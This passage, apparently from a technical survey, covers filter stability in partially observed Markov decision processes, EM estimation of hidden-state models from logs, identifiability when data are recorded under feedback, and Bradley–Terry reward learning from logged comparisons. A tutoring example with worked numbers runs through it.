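Kara and Yüksel state the theorem for systems with actions. Since $\kappa_P$ is the minimum over all actions, the same rate holds under any policy, including one that reacts to the whole recorded history. They also note that convergence on average implies convergence in individual sessions. If the expected distance between the filters falls geometrically, the probabilities that the distance exceeds a fixed positive threshold at each step have a finite sum, so with probability one it exceeds that threshold only finitely many times.

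### Why a Bayes step can enlarge a gap

In the table above, silence widened the distance from 0.12 to 0.14 even though both filters processed it correctly. The reason is easier to see in odds. After the prediction step, the first filter's odds that the student follows are 1.86 to 1 and the second's are 3.35 to 1, which is 1.80 times as high. A nod multiplies both odds by four and silence divides both by four, so the second filter's odds remain 1.80 times the first's.

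When two beliefs differ by a fixed odds ratio, their probabilities differ most near one half and little near 0 or 1. A nod moves both filters' beliefs towards 1, where the probabilities are close together. Silence goes against both filters' predictions and moves their beliefs towards one half, where the same odds ratio produces a larger difference in probability.

A single observation can move two filters much further apart. For example, suppose a student's state stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.99, and the student's signs are right with probability 0.99. After a run of silences, one filter puts the probability that the student follows at 0.0001 and the other puts it at 0.01. An unexpected nod then moves them to 0.50 and 0.67, which increases the distance between them from 0.01 to 0.16.

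For the tutor's signs, such increases never outweigh the decreases on average, but they can when there are three or more hidden states. McDonald and Yüksel give an example with the true prior (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) and the false prior (0.20, 0.65, 0.15), which are 0.15 apart. The three states produce the three observations with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1, 0). After one observation, the expected distance rises from 0.15 to 0.186. Because the Bayes step alone increases the expected disagreement here, only a sufficiently strong prediction step can guarantee that the two filters converge.

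Part of the difficulty is the choice of distance. Kim and Mehta (2023), in *Variance Decay Property for Filter Stability*, review an older result that the expected relative entropy between the correct filter and a wrongly started one never increases. Relative entropy is $\sum_s p(s)\log(p(s)/q(s))$ for a true distribution $p$ and a false one $q$. In McDonald and Yüksel's example, its expected value falls from 0.139 to 0.104 while the total variation distance rises. The reduction equals the relative entropy between the two filters' predictions of the observation, so it is largest when those predictions differ most. But relative entropy may level off above zero, and Kim and Mehta note that it is hard to find conditions under which it vanishes.

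### A fresh error at every step

An offline learner faces a harder problem because its tables are estimated. Zolnouri and Cayci's Theorem 4.1 extends McDonald and Yüksel's argument to this case by comparing a filter that uses the learned model with one that uses the true model on the same history. Both filters start from the correct distribution.

The theorem concerns log-linear models, in which each entry of a table is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. For example, a transition probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(s,a,s'))$, where the features $\phi$ are known and the learner estimates the weights $\theta$. This form makes every transition and observation possible, so neither filter ever rules out a state.

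The proof changes the learned filter into the true one in three moves and bounds the effect of each:

1. Replace the learned observation table with the true one, keeping the learned transitions and the learned filter's previous belief.
2. Replace the learned transition table with the true one, still keeping the previous belief.
3. Replace the previous belief with the correct one.

The total distance is at most the sum of the three, by the triangle inequality. Let $e_k$ be the expected distance between the filters at step $k$. Let $\varepsilon_P$ be the largest total variation distance between a learned row of the transition table and the true row, and let $\varepsilon_\Phi$ be the same quantity for the observation table.

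Replacing the observation table changes the belief by at most $2\varepsilon_\Phi$ on average, if the observation comes from the distribution that the learned filter's prediction implies under the true observation table. The student's actual sign comes from a different distribution, because the learned filter's prediction is wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci correct for this by adding the distance between the two distributions, which is at most $(1-\kappa_\Phi)$ times the distance between the learned and true filters' predictions. Replacing the transition table requires a similar correction. The last move needs no correction because it compares two filters that both use the true tables, so McDonald and Yüksel's theorem applies directly.

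| Change | New error | Multiple of the old error $e_k$ | That multiple for the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation table | $2\varepsilon_\Phi + (1-\kappa_\Phi)\varepsilon_P$ | $(1-\kappa_P)(1-\kappa_\Phi)$ | 0.18 |
| Transition table | $(2-\kappa_\Phi)\varepsilon_P$ | $(1-\kappa_P)(1-\kappa_\Phi)$ | 0.18 |
| Previous belief | none | $(1-\kappa_P)(2-\kappa_\Phi)$ | 0.48 |
| Total | $c = 2\varepsilon_\Phi + (3-2\kappa_\Phi)\varepsilon_P$ | $\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$ | 0.84 |

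The result is the recursion $e_{k+1} \le \alpha e_k + c$. Because the filters start together, $e_0$ is zero, and applying the recursion $t$ times gives

$$e_t \le c\,(1+\alpha+\dots+\alpha^{t-1}) = \frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the bound rises towards a plateau of $c/(1-\alpha)$. Zolnouri and Cayci give $c$ as $B\left(\delta_w + \tfrac{3-2\kappa_\Phi}{2}\delta_\theta\right)$, where $B$ is the largest allowed length of a feature list and $\delta_w$ and $\delta_\theta$ are the errors in the observation and transition weights. Halving both errors therefore halves the plateau.

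The new condition is stricter than McDonald and Yüksel's. Suppose the student's present state had a little more influence on the next one, so that $\kappa_P$ was 0.6 instead of 0.7. McDonald and Yüksel's factor would be 0.64, so the error from a wrong starting belief would still fade. But $\alpha$ would be 1.12, so the bound on the error from a wrong model would grow without limit. The filter might still work, since Zolnouri and Cayci present their condition as sufficient and don't claim that it is necessary.

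More informative signs also make the condition harder to meet. With $\kappa_P$ at 0.7, $\alpha$ stays below 1 only if $\kappa_\Phi$ is above 0.22, so the tutor's signs must be right less than about 89 per cent of the time. If $\kappa_P$ is at least 0.75, the condition holds for any observation table with some overlap.

Zolnouri and Cayci define the coefficients as minimums over all the tables that the learner might choose. In the tutoring example, if these include a table whose signs are right 90 per cent of the time, $\kappa_\Phi$ drops to 0.2 and $\alpha$ rises to 1.02, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply. But the proof uses only the overlaps of the true tables, for which $\alpha$ is 0.84.

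### The size of the bound

For the tutor who overrates the signs, $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon_P$ is zero, so $c$ is 0.2. The plateau is 0.2 / 0.16 = 1.25, which is useless as a bound because a total variation distance can't exceed 1. The bound passes 1 at the tenth step, while the actual error stays near 0.09. The transition table is correct in this example, so the second move changes nothing. Dropping its 0.18 lowers $\alpha$ to 0.66 and the plateau to 0.59, still more than six times the actual error.

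The bound becomes informative when the model is nearly right. If the tutor estimated the reliability of the signs at 0.81, the general plateau would be 0.125. The theorem thus shows that errors stay bounded and shrink in proportion to the model's error, but it predicts their size poorly.

A reward estimate depends on beliefs throughout a session, so Zolnouri and Cayci also bound the average error over $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this average is at most

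$$\frac{2c}{1-\alpha} + \frac{2}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{2c\log(1/\delta)}{T}} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{T(1-\alpha)}\left(\frac{4}{3}+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The last two terms allow for unlucky runs of observations and approach zero in long sessions. But with the tutor's $\alpha$ of 0.84 and a probability of 95 per cent, the last term alone is about $222/T$. So even for a perfect model, the bound is above 1 until the session has more than 221 steps, and few tutoring sessions are that long.

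The coefficients may also be hard to guarantee. Zolnouri and Cayci derive a lower bound on the overlaps from the size of the features and weights, and show that the bound doesn't fall to zero just because the number of states grows. But when there are many states, the bound guarantees a $\kappa_P$ of 0.75 only if no next state can be more than a third likelier than any other. They therefore recommend calculating the overlaps from the actual tables. In their own four-state example, this gives $\kappa_P = 0.71$, $\kappa_\Phi = 0.32$ and $\alpha = 0.88$, so the error plateaus at more than eight times the one-step error. A learner who has only a log must calculate the overlaps from estimated tables, so the certificate is subject to the same errors it is supposed to limit.

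The theorem also has a version for two-layer neural networks. It assumes that training leaves the weights close to their random starting values, so the network behaves almost like a log-linear model. The remaining difference from a log-linear model adds an error at each step that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width.

### The simulation

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the theorem on random log-linear models with 20 hidden states, 10 actions and 20 observations, over sessions of 25 steps. They sorted the models into regimes by their value of $\alpha$ and kept five in each. They then shifted each model's weights by a set amount to create a "learned" model. Finally, they generated 50 observation histories from each true model and ran both the true and learned filters on every history.

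The average error rose from zero and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. It was larger in regimes with a higher $\alpha$ and grew roughly in proportion to the shift in the weights. In a separate test of that proportionality, with $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 0.40, the error and the bound both rose almost linearly. The measured errors stayed below the bound, and Zolnouri and Cayci attribute the gap to the bound's worst-case constants.

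They selected the models for their values of $\alpha$, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real systems meet the condition. They also made the learned model by artificially disturbing the true one, whereas a model estimated from a log may have larger errors where the log has little data. For each model, the simulation repeated the single action with the least overlap instead of using a policy to choose actions. This is a severe test of forgetting, but it leaves out policy-induced drift.

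### Forgetting measured by odds

McDonald and Yüksel's theorem is about averages because the Bayes step can increase the total variation distance. An alternative is to use a distance that the Bayes step leaves alone. For two hidden states, the ratio between the filters' odds has this property, as the example of 1.80 showed. Its logarithm is the Hilbert metric. With more states, the metric takes the ratio $p(s)/q(s)$ for every state and compares the largest with the smallest:

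$$h(p,q) = \log \frac{\max_s p(s)/q(s)}{\min_s p(s)/q(s)}.$$

If every observation is possible in every state, only the prediction step changes the Hilbert distance between two filters' beliefs, and it can only reduce it. Kara and Yüksel show that this step multiplies the distance by at most $\tanh(H/4)$, where $H$ is the largest Hilbert distance that can remain between two predictions. For both of the tutor's actions, $H$ is $\log 4$, so the bound is one third. When the tutor explained to students whose filters had started at 0.5 and 0.9, the ratio of the odds fell from 9 to 1.80, and the distance, which is the logarithm of that ratio, fell from 2.20 to 0.59.

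The factor applies to every sequence of signs, however unlucky. Since the total variation distance is at most 0.91 times the Hilbert distance, the two filters must be within 0.08 of each other after three steps. This guarantee is stronger than one about averages, but it depends on stronger assumptions. The transition table must be "mixing", which for a finite table means that each column is either entirely zero or entirely positive. McDonald and Yüksel consider this very restrictive and give a table that violates it:

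$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.50 \\ 0 & 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column has both zero and positive entries, so the Hilbert distance between two predictions can be infinite. But the overlap coefficient is 0.6, which is enough for the effect of a wrong initial belief to fade for any observation table.

They also point out that rates from mixing conditions may be close to 1. For the tutor, Kara and Yüksel's general formula, which uses the smallest observation probability as well as the mixing constant, gives a rate of 0.85 per step, much slower than the directly calculated rate of one third.

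Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, rely on filter stability to justify policies that use only a short window of recent history. They assume that every transition and every observation has at least some minimum probability, and state that the total variation distance then shrinks at every step for every observation. The student with the 99 per cent probabilities is a counterexample. Every entry in that student's tables is at least 0.01, yet a single nod increased the distance from 0.01 to 0.16. Under the same assumptions, the Hilbert metric can be used to prove that the filters converge geometrically on every path, but the bound includes a constant factor that allows the total variation distance to increase temporarily.

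### Observations that identify the hidden state

Kim and Mehta divide the research on filter stability into two cases. In the first, the hidden state forgets its own past, so the filter does too, as in all the results above. In the second, the observations carry enough information to correct a wrong initial belief even if the state never forgets. Both ideas are intuitive but took a long time to prove. An influential 1996 paper by Ocone and Pardoux relied on earlier work by Kunita that turned out to contain a gap, and a complete solution appeared only towards 2010.

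Kara and Yüksel describe a simple condition for the second case, called one-step observability. It requires that any function of the hidden state can be approximated by the expected value of some function of the observation. For example, the tutor could score each nod as 4/3 and each silence as −1/3. The expected score is then 1 for a student who follows and 0 for a confused one, so the average score over many students estimates the share who follow. For a finite system, such scores exist when the rank of the observation table equals the number of hidden states. If signs were right only half the time, both rows of the table would be the same and no scores could distinguish the students who follow from the confused ones.

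Under this condition, the predictions of two filters started from different beliefs converge with probability one under every policy. The theorem holds however slowly the state changes, but it gives no rate of convergence. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* likewise notes that weaker conditions are enough for stability if one doesn't need an explicit rate. A guarantee without a rate has little practical value for a session of 25 steps.

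Two filters that start from different distributions partly converge even without observability. Kim and Mehta study a continuous-time setting where the observation is a signal plus random noise. In this setting, half the expected squared difference between the filters' predictions of the signal, integrated over all time, is at most the relative entropy between their starting distributions. A wrong starting distribution therefore can't cause a lasting error in predicting the signal, only in beliefs about aspects of the state that don't affect it.

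Kim and Mehta's own condition covers both cases. They take the ratio between the correct and incorrect beliefs at the end of a session and average it backwards to get a function of the starting state. If the variance of this function tends to zero as sessions get longer, the filter forgets its starting belief. They guarantee this with a version of the Poincaré inequality, a standard tool for showing that a random process converges to a steady state, and relate the inequality both to how the state itself forgets where it started and to the information in the observations.

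### Nearly deterministic systems

Many practical systems change slowly and have accurate sensors. A student's misconception may last for weeks, and a patient's chronic illness for years. The rows of such systems' tables barely overlap, so the conditions based on $\kappa_P$ and $\kappa_\Phi$ fail even if the filter works. For the student with the 99 per cent probabilities, both coefficients are 0.02. McDonald and Yüksel's factor is 1.94 and $\alpha$ is 3.86, both far above 1. The Hilbert metric still guarantees convergence, but by a factor of only 0.98 per step. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be conservative for systems that are nearly deterministic or mix slowly.

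In the extreme case, the student's state never changes, and signs are right with probability 0.8. Then $\kappa_P$ is zero, and the odds of a filter that started at 0.9 remain nine times those of a filter that started at 0.5, so the Hilbert distance never shrinks. But the signs still reveal the state. Once a student who follows has nodded four more times than they have not, the two beliefs are 0.9996 and 0.996, both close enough to the truth that the wrong start is harmless.

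A wrong model is much more dangerous in such a system. Suppose that students who follow actually nod 80 per cent of the time and confused students 20 per cent, but the learned table puts these rates at 99 and 40 per cent. The learned filter treats each nod as evidence of about 2.5 to 1 that the student follows, and each silence as evidence of 60 to 1 that the student is confused. A student who follows gives about four nods for every silence. Four nods multiply the odds that the student follows by about 37.5 and the silence divides them by 60, so the odds fall by more than a third with every five signs. The filter becomes increasingly certain that a student who follows is confused, and its error approaches 1.

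No entry in the learned table was off by more than 0.2. The observability theorem doesn't rule out this outcome, because it assumes correct tables. If the student's state changed occasionally, each prediction step would make the belief less certain and limit the accumulated error. Theorem 4.1 depends on this effect, which is why its condition requires so much overlap between the transition rows.

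## Estimating the hidden-state model from the log

If the log included the hidden states, the learner could estimate the transition and observation tables by counting. For example, to find how often a student who follows still follows after an explanation, the learner would divide the number of such cases by the number of explanations given to students who followed.

Without the states, the learner looks for the tables $\Theta$ that maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded sessions $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$, given their actions:

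$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \sum_{Z} P_\Theta(Y_i, Z).$$

The inner sum over sequences $Z$ of hidden states couples all the table entries, so no simple formula gives their best values. The usual solution is expectation-maximisation (EM), which replaces the missing counts with expected counts and repeatedly improves them.

### One round of expectation-maximisation

EM starts from a guess at the tables and repeats these steps:

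1. Use the current tables to calculate how probable each hidden state was at each moment of each session, given the whole session.
2. Add up these probabilities to get expected counts of transitions and signs.
3. Divide the counts to get new tables, and return to step 1.

The first step, called smoothing, differs from belief filtering because it also uses later observations. It runs the filter forwards to get the beliefs $b_k$ and predictions $\bar b_{k+1}$, then works backwards from the end of the session. If $\gamma_k(s)$ is the smoothed probability of state $s$ at step $k$, and $\xi_k(s,s')$ that of a move from $s$ to $s'$, then

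$$\xi_k(s,s') = \frac{b_k(s)\,P(s' \mid s,a_k)}{\bar b_{k+1}(s')}\,\gamma_{k+1}(s'), \qquad \gamma_k(s) = \sum_{s'} \xi_k(s,s').$$

The new probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ is the sum of $\xi_k(s,s')$ over all steps with that action, divided by the sum of $\gamma_k(s)$ over the same steps.

Suppose a log contains only Ana's session (explain, nod, explain, nod) and Ben's (advance, silence, advance, nod). The starting guess has the right transition table but sets the reliability of the signs to 0.9 instead of 0.8. After Ben's silence, the filter puts the probability that he is following at 0.06. His later nod makes it more likely that he was already following, so smoothing raises this probability to 0.10. Smoothing also raises the probability that Ana is following at her first nod, from 0.94 to 0.96.

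The four smoothed probabilities that a sign was correct add up to 3.54, so the new reliability is 3.54 / 4, or about 0.89. The transition table changes much more:

| Probability of following next | Expected cases | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, "explain" | 1.527 of 1.564 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Confused, "explain" | 0.405 of 0.436 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Follows, "advance" | 0.167 of 0.522 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
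| Confused, "advance" | 0.650 of 1.478 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The likelihood of the two sessions rises from 0.076 to 0.195. EM can never lower it, because step 3 maximises the expected log-probability of the completed data, and the log-likelihood improves by at least as much as that expectation does. The true tables give these sessions a likelihood of only 0.078, so the algorithm has fitted chance patterns in the four signs, which only a larger log would correct.

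The estimate depends on the starting guess even when the log is large. If the guess gives both hidden states identical rows in every table and equal starting probabilities, smoothing can't distinguish them, so the new rows are also identical and the algorithm never separates the states. Yang, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2015), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm*, studied EM for hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs with a single action. They note that EM can stop at local optima, but prove that it converges geometrically to a small region around the best solution if it starts close enough.

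### Gradient steps with a preconditioner

Zolnouri and Cayci prove a result of this local kind for log-linear models with actions. In such a model, one weight can affect many table entries, so the learner can't refit each row by division. Their version of EM takes a step uphill instead. For the transition weights, the direction of the step is

$$\sum_k \sum_{s,s'} \xi_k(s,s')\Big[\phi(s,a_k,s') - \sum_x P_\theta(x \mid s,a_k)\,\phi(s,a_k,x)\Big].$$

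The bracket is the difference between the features of a transition that may have happened and the average features that the model predicts. When this difference averages to zero over the log, the weights stop changing.

A plain gradient step can be too long for weights that strongly affect the data and too short for those that hardly affect it. Zolnouri and Cayci therefore multiply the gradient $g$ by the inverse of a matrix $\hat\Sigma$:

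$$\Theta_{\text{new}} = \Theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\hat\Sigma^{-1} g,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix estimates how much the sessions would reveal about each combination of weights if the log contained the hidden states. The algorithm calculates it once, from a separate pilot sample, and then keeps it fixed.

The speed of convergence depends on how much of this information remains when the states are hidden. Let $\nu$ be the remaining share for the worst-determined combination of weights. Near the truth, with a step size of 1 and unlimited data, each iteration multiplies the error by at most about $1-\nu$. If $\nu = 0.1$, the error shrinks by at least about 10 per cent per iteration. With a finite log, the error shrinks to a level set by sampling error, and further iterations do not reduce the bound on the error.

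The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The starting weights are already close to the true ones.
- The pilot sample is independent of the main one, and the preliminary weights used to analyse it come from neither sample.
- The logged action sequence is informative enough for the observations to determine every combination of weights.
- The overlap condition $\alpha < 1$ from the filter theorem holds.

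The first assumption leaves much of the practical problem unsolved. Zolnouri and Cayci suggest finding the starting weights with spectral methods, which estimate a model from correlations between observations and need no initial guess. The theorem also assumes that every trajectory follows the same action sequence, which is true of few logs of human decisions. In the tutoring example, every student would receive the same explanations and advances in the same order, regardless of the signs they gave.

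When the assumptions hold, the filter theorem converts the remaining error in the weights into a bound on the error in the beliefs.

### The estimation experiment

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the method on five simulated models with 25 hidden states and 15 actions. They ran ten trials per model, each with 25,000 pilot trajectories and 80,000 trajectories for estimation. Every trajectory had 200 steps, and a balanced schedule used each action about 13 times. For comparison, they ran an idealised iteration that approximated the effect of unlimited data.

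| After 20 iterations | Median error as a share of the starting error |
|---|---|
| Idealised iteration | about 0.29 |
| Estimate from 80,000 trajectories | about 0.42 |
| Theoretical bound, evaluated numerically | about 0.53 |

The two error curves were close at first, then the finite-sample curve levelled off above the idealised one, as the theorem predicts. Much of the remaining error is due to slow convergence rather than a shortage of data. Even the idealised iteration removed only about 6 per cent of its error per round on average, so it was still far from the truth after 20 rounds.

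Zolnouri and Cayci generated candidate models at random and kept five that passed numerical checks, including a check that the idealised update converged, so the five were not typical. All had $\alpha$ between 0.498 and 0.500, and every run started inside the region where the theory applies. The experiment therefore shows that the theorem's conditions can hold and that the algorithm then behaves as predicted. It can't show how often real systems meet them, which Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge, or whether a learner could find a suitable starting point from a log.

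### Actions missing from the log

If the tutor never advanced, the likelihood contains no factor for the transition rows of "advance". When those rows have their own parameters, every value fits the log equally well. The expected counts for the action are all zero, so the EM update for those rows is zero divided by zero, and a gradient method leaves the parameters at their starting values. The information assumption in Zolnouri and Cayci's theorem rules this case out.

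A model that shares parameters across actions will still produce an estimate for an action missing from the log. Suppose the log contains only full and half-length explanations, and a student who is following keeps following with odds of 4 to 1 after a full explanation and 2 to 1 after a half-length one. A log-linear model with explanation length as a feature extrapolates to odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.50, when the tutor skips the explanation and advances. This happens to be correct in the tutoring example, but if the true probability were 0.30, the log would be the same and the model would still predict 0.50. More sessions with the same two actions would make the estimate more precise, but they would not test the assumption that the log-odds are linear in explanation length.

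Sharing parameters is often still necessary, because an unconstrained transition table with 25 states and 15 actions has 9,000 independent probabilities. But a learner who uses a shared model to evaluate a rare action should know how much of the estimate comes from the log and how much from the choice of features.

### Hidden states that look alike

Some features of a model remain unknown even if the log contains every action many times. The simplest is which name belongs to which state. Swapping "follows" and "confused" throughout the tables doesn't change the model's predictions about signs, so someone must decide which state is which before assigning a reward to either.

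Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) prove a more serious limit in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*. They construct two models that have different transitions but give the same probabilities to all future observations under every sequence of actions. In the tutoring example, "confused" might cover both lost and bored students. If both kinds show the same signs and are equally likely to come next after each action, the log can't reveal how often a lost student becomes bored. This doesn't affect predictions of the signs, but it matters if the reward differs between lost and bored students.

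Their own method therefore recovers transitions only between groups of look-alike states. It builds a large table of the probabilities of future observations given past ones, and under their assumptions the rank of this table equals the number of hidden states. The method estimates the table by counting how often observations follow a given sequence of actions. These estimates are accurate only if the actions did not respond to earlier observations, which holds for their data because the exploration was random. With a logger who advances after nods, the same counting would produce the distorted share found earlier, 0.93 instead of 0.59.

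### Data recorded under feedback

Control engineers faced a related problem long before offline reinforcement learning. Estimating a model from inputs and outputs, which they call system identification, becomes difficult when a controller chooses the inputs in response to the outputs. *Fast Sampling for System Identification* (2025) cites a 1989 paper on designing experiments for this situation.

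Models that fit a log equally well can make different predictions once the policy changes. For example, let $y$ be a heated room's deviation from its target temperature and $u$ the heater setting, with $y_{k+1} = 0.9\,y_k + 0.5\,u_k$ plus noise. If the controller always sets $u_k = -0.8\,y_k$, then $y_{k+1}$ is about $0.5\,y_k$ throughout the log. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0, which would mean that the heater does nothing, fit the data as well as the true ones, and so do 1.3 and 1. If an engineer doubles the controller's response to $-1.6\,y_k$, the true model predicts that the next deviation will be 0.1 times the present one, while the other two predict 0.5 and −0.3 times.

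The same thing can happen with hidden states. Suppose each tutoring session opens with a sign from the student, either a nod or silence, and half the students are following at that point. Suppose also that the logger always advances after a nod and always explains after silence. The table compares the true model with two others.

| | Alternative A | True model | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of signs | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.850 |
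| Following next: follows, "explain" | 0.764 | 0.800 | 0.871 |
| Following next: confused, "explain" | 0.508 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Following next: follows, "advance" | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Following next: confused, "advance" | 0.236 | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| Nod after "nod, advance" | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Nod after "silence, explain" | 53.6% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Nod after "nod, explain" (never logged) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 72.0% |

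Apart from rounding, the three models give the same probability to every session this logger could produce, however long. A continuous range of models between them does the same. The model EM finds depends on its starting guess. The log contains plenty of both actions and sequential ignorability holds, but positivity fails because each action followed only one kind of sign. If the logger sometimes explained after a nod, a large enough log would rule out the alternatives. Zolnouri and Cayci's setting avoids this failure because its actions are fixed in advance, so each can follow any sign.

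Feedback can also bias an estimate. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that methods that ignore this feedback may not recover the true system even from infinite data. Noise changes the output and the controller reacts to it, so the input becomes correlated with the noise. Maximum likelihood with a correctly specified hidden-state model avoids this bias if sequential ignorability holds, but it can't supply the missing variation in the actions.

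Engineers supply that variation by adding a random signal to the controller's input. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), the user designs this signal to make the input informative. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) also uses it to remove bias. In the heater example, the added signal is unrelated to the existing noise, so any later temperature change that correlates with it must come from the heater. Dividing the signal's covariance with the next temperature by its covariance with the heater setting gives the heater's true effect, 0.5. An offline learner can't add such a signal, so it has to rely on whatever accidental variation the logger's decisions contain.

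### How much data is enough

Recent finite-sample results make this dependence on the logger explicit. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* bounds the error, up to a renaming of the states, in the transition and observation tables of any candidate model whose likelihood is close to the true model's. The bound holds regardless of the algorithm that found the candidate, but it requires the logger to take every action with at least some probability $\pi_{\min}$ after every observation.

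The proof bounds the squared errors of the candidate's predictions for pairs of successive observations, because single observations contain too little information about transitions. The bound includes the factor $8/\pi_{\min}$. This factor is 16 if the logger chooses between explaining and advancing by coin toss, and 800 if it departs from a fixed rule one time in a hundred. If the logger never departs from the rule, the bound is infinite.

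When there are no more hidden states than possible observations, the theorem also requires that different mixtures of hidden states produce different observation frequencies, and that different mixtures before an action lead to different mixtures after it. The tutor's tables meet both conditions. Every hidden state must also keep recurring in the logged interactions. The theorem applies automatically to a maximum likelihood estimate, but it may not apply to the result of an EM run that stops at a poor local optimum, because the likelihood there can be far below that of the true model.

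Jordan and Kamgarpour count how often each observation follows each window of the last $m$ observations and the actions between them, and use these frequencies as the model instead of estimating the hidden-state tables. For a fixed window, the error in the frequencies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the log's length, down to a limit set by what the window leaves out. They prove this assuming that actions are chosen uniformly at random and that all transitions and observations have a minimum probability.

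The required length of the log grows exponentially with the window. In the tutoring example, the formula requires a window of 37 observations to get every frequency within 0.1 of its target, and a log of more than $10^{80}$ steps. This is a worst-case figure, and the proof relies on beliefs contracting at every step, to which the student with the 99 per cent probabilities is a counterexample. In a small simulation with windows of one to five observations, the learned policies approached the best value possible for their window as the log grew. But the simulation chose its actions at random, which a teacher or a doctor would rarely do.

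## Learning a reward from logged comparisons

A learner with an estimated hidden-state model can compute beliefs along two recorded sessions and search for a reward that explains which one a rater preferred. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the standard procedure for logs that record the full state. The learner fits a reward to the compared pairs, uses it to score every step in the log, and trains a policy on the scored log with an ordinary offline algorithm. Any error in the reward therefore also affects sessions that nobody compared.

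### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between rewards and judgements is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two sessions have total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the rater prefers the first with probability

$$\sigma(R_1 - R_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent.

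Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \mu^\top f(s,a)$, so the learner only has to estimate the weights $\mu$. Because the state is hidden, they average each step's features under the belief $b$, which gives $f(b,a) = \sum_s b(s) f(s,a)$. They add these averages up over each session and subtract the second session's total from the first's to get the feature difference $x$. The rater prefers the first session with probability $\sigma(\mu^\top x)$.

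For example, suppose raters like the tutor to advance when the student follows and dislike it equally when the student is confused. A single feature can represent this. It is 1 when the tutor advances and the student follows, −1 when the tutor advances and the student is confused, and 0 when the tutor explains. Under a belief $b$ that the student follows, an advance contributes $2b-1$. Ana's tutor only explained, so her total is 0. Ben's tutor advanced at a belief of 0.5, which contributes 0, and again at 0.12, which contributes −0.76. Ana's total is therefore 0.76 higher than Ben's, and if the true weight is 1, raters prefer her session 68 per cent of the time.

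The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the rater preferred the first session of pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is

$$\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(\mu^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\mu^\top x_i)\big)\Big],$$

and its gradient is $\sum_i \big(y_i - \sigma(\mu^\top x_i)\big)\,x_i$. Each pair moves the weights along its own feature difference, in proportion to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. The function is concave, so this fit has no poor local optima, unlike EM. But if a few labels all point the same way, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow. Zolnouri and Cayci therefore limit the length of $\mu$ to a radius $R$.

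Some properties of the reward remain unknown however many labels the log contains. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that comparisons between two answers to the same prompt determine the reward only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Similarly, adding one point to the reward at every step of two equally long sessions doesn't change the difference between their total rewards.

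Raters sometimes rank several answers at once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that a learner can split each ranking into pairs and still recover the reward. Fitting the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples.

### From two recorded histories to a reward

Zolnouri and Cayci's Algorithm 1 combines the belief filter with the Bradley–Terry fit:

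1. For both sessions in a pair, start from the known initial distribution of hidden states.
2. Run the filter with the learned tables over each session's recorded actions and observations.
3. Average the reward features under each belief, add them up over each session and subtract one total from the other.
4. After processing every pair, find the weights within radius $R$ that maximise the likelihood of the labels.

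The labels don't depend on the learned tables, but the feature differences do. If the tutor sets the reliability of the signs at 0.9 instead of 0.8, its calculation for Ana and Ben changes as follows.

| | True tables | Learned tables |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Ben follows, before the second "advance" | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Feature difference, Ana minus Ben | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Weight that fits a 68 per cent preference for Ana | 1.00 | 0.86 |

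With unlimited labels on this pair, the learned weight would converge to 0.86. Extra labels would confirm that 68 per cent of raters prefer Ana's session but would not reveal the mistake about Ben.

The method also assumes that the rater's preference depends only on the correct beliefs given the recorded history. This fails if raters know the hidden state. Suppose one session is worth four points more than another if its student was following, which has probability 0.25, and the two are otherwise equal. The expected difference is one point, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the first session 73 per cent of the time. Raters who know the state would prefer it 98 per cent of the time when the student was following and 50 per cent when not, or 62 per cent overall. Fitting the model to their labels would therefore give biased weights even with correct beliefs.

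### Accuracy relative to the log

Labels are informative only about features that differ between the compared sessions. If every session in the log contains the same amount of praise, raters' choices can't be used to learn how much they value it. Good coverage for reward learning therefore requires variation between the two sessions in a pair, as well as many examples.

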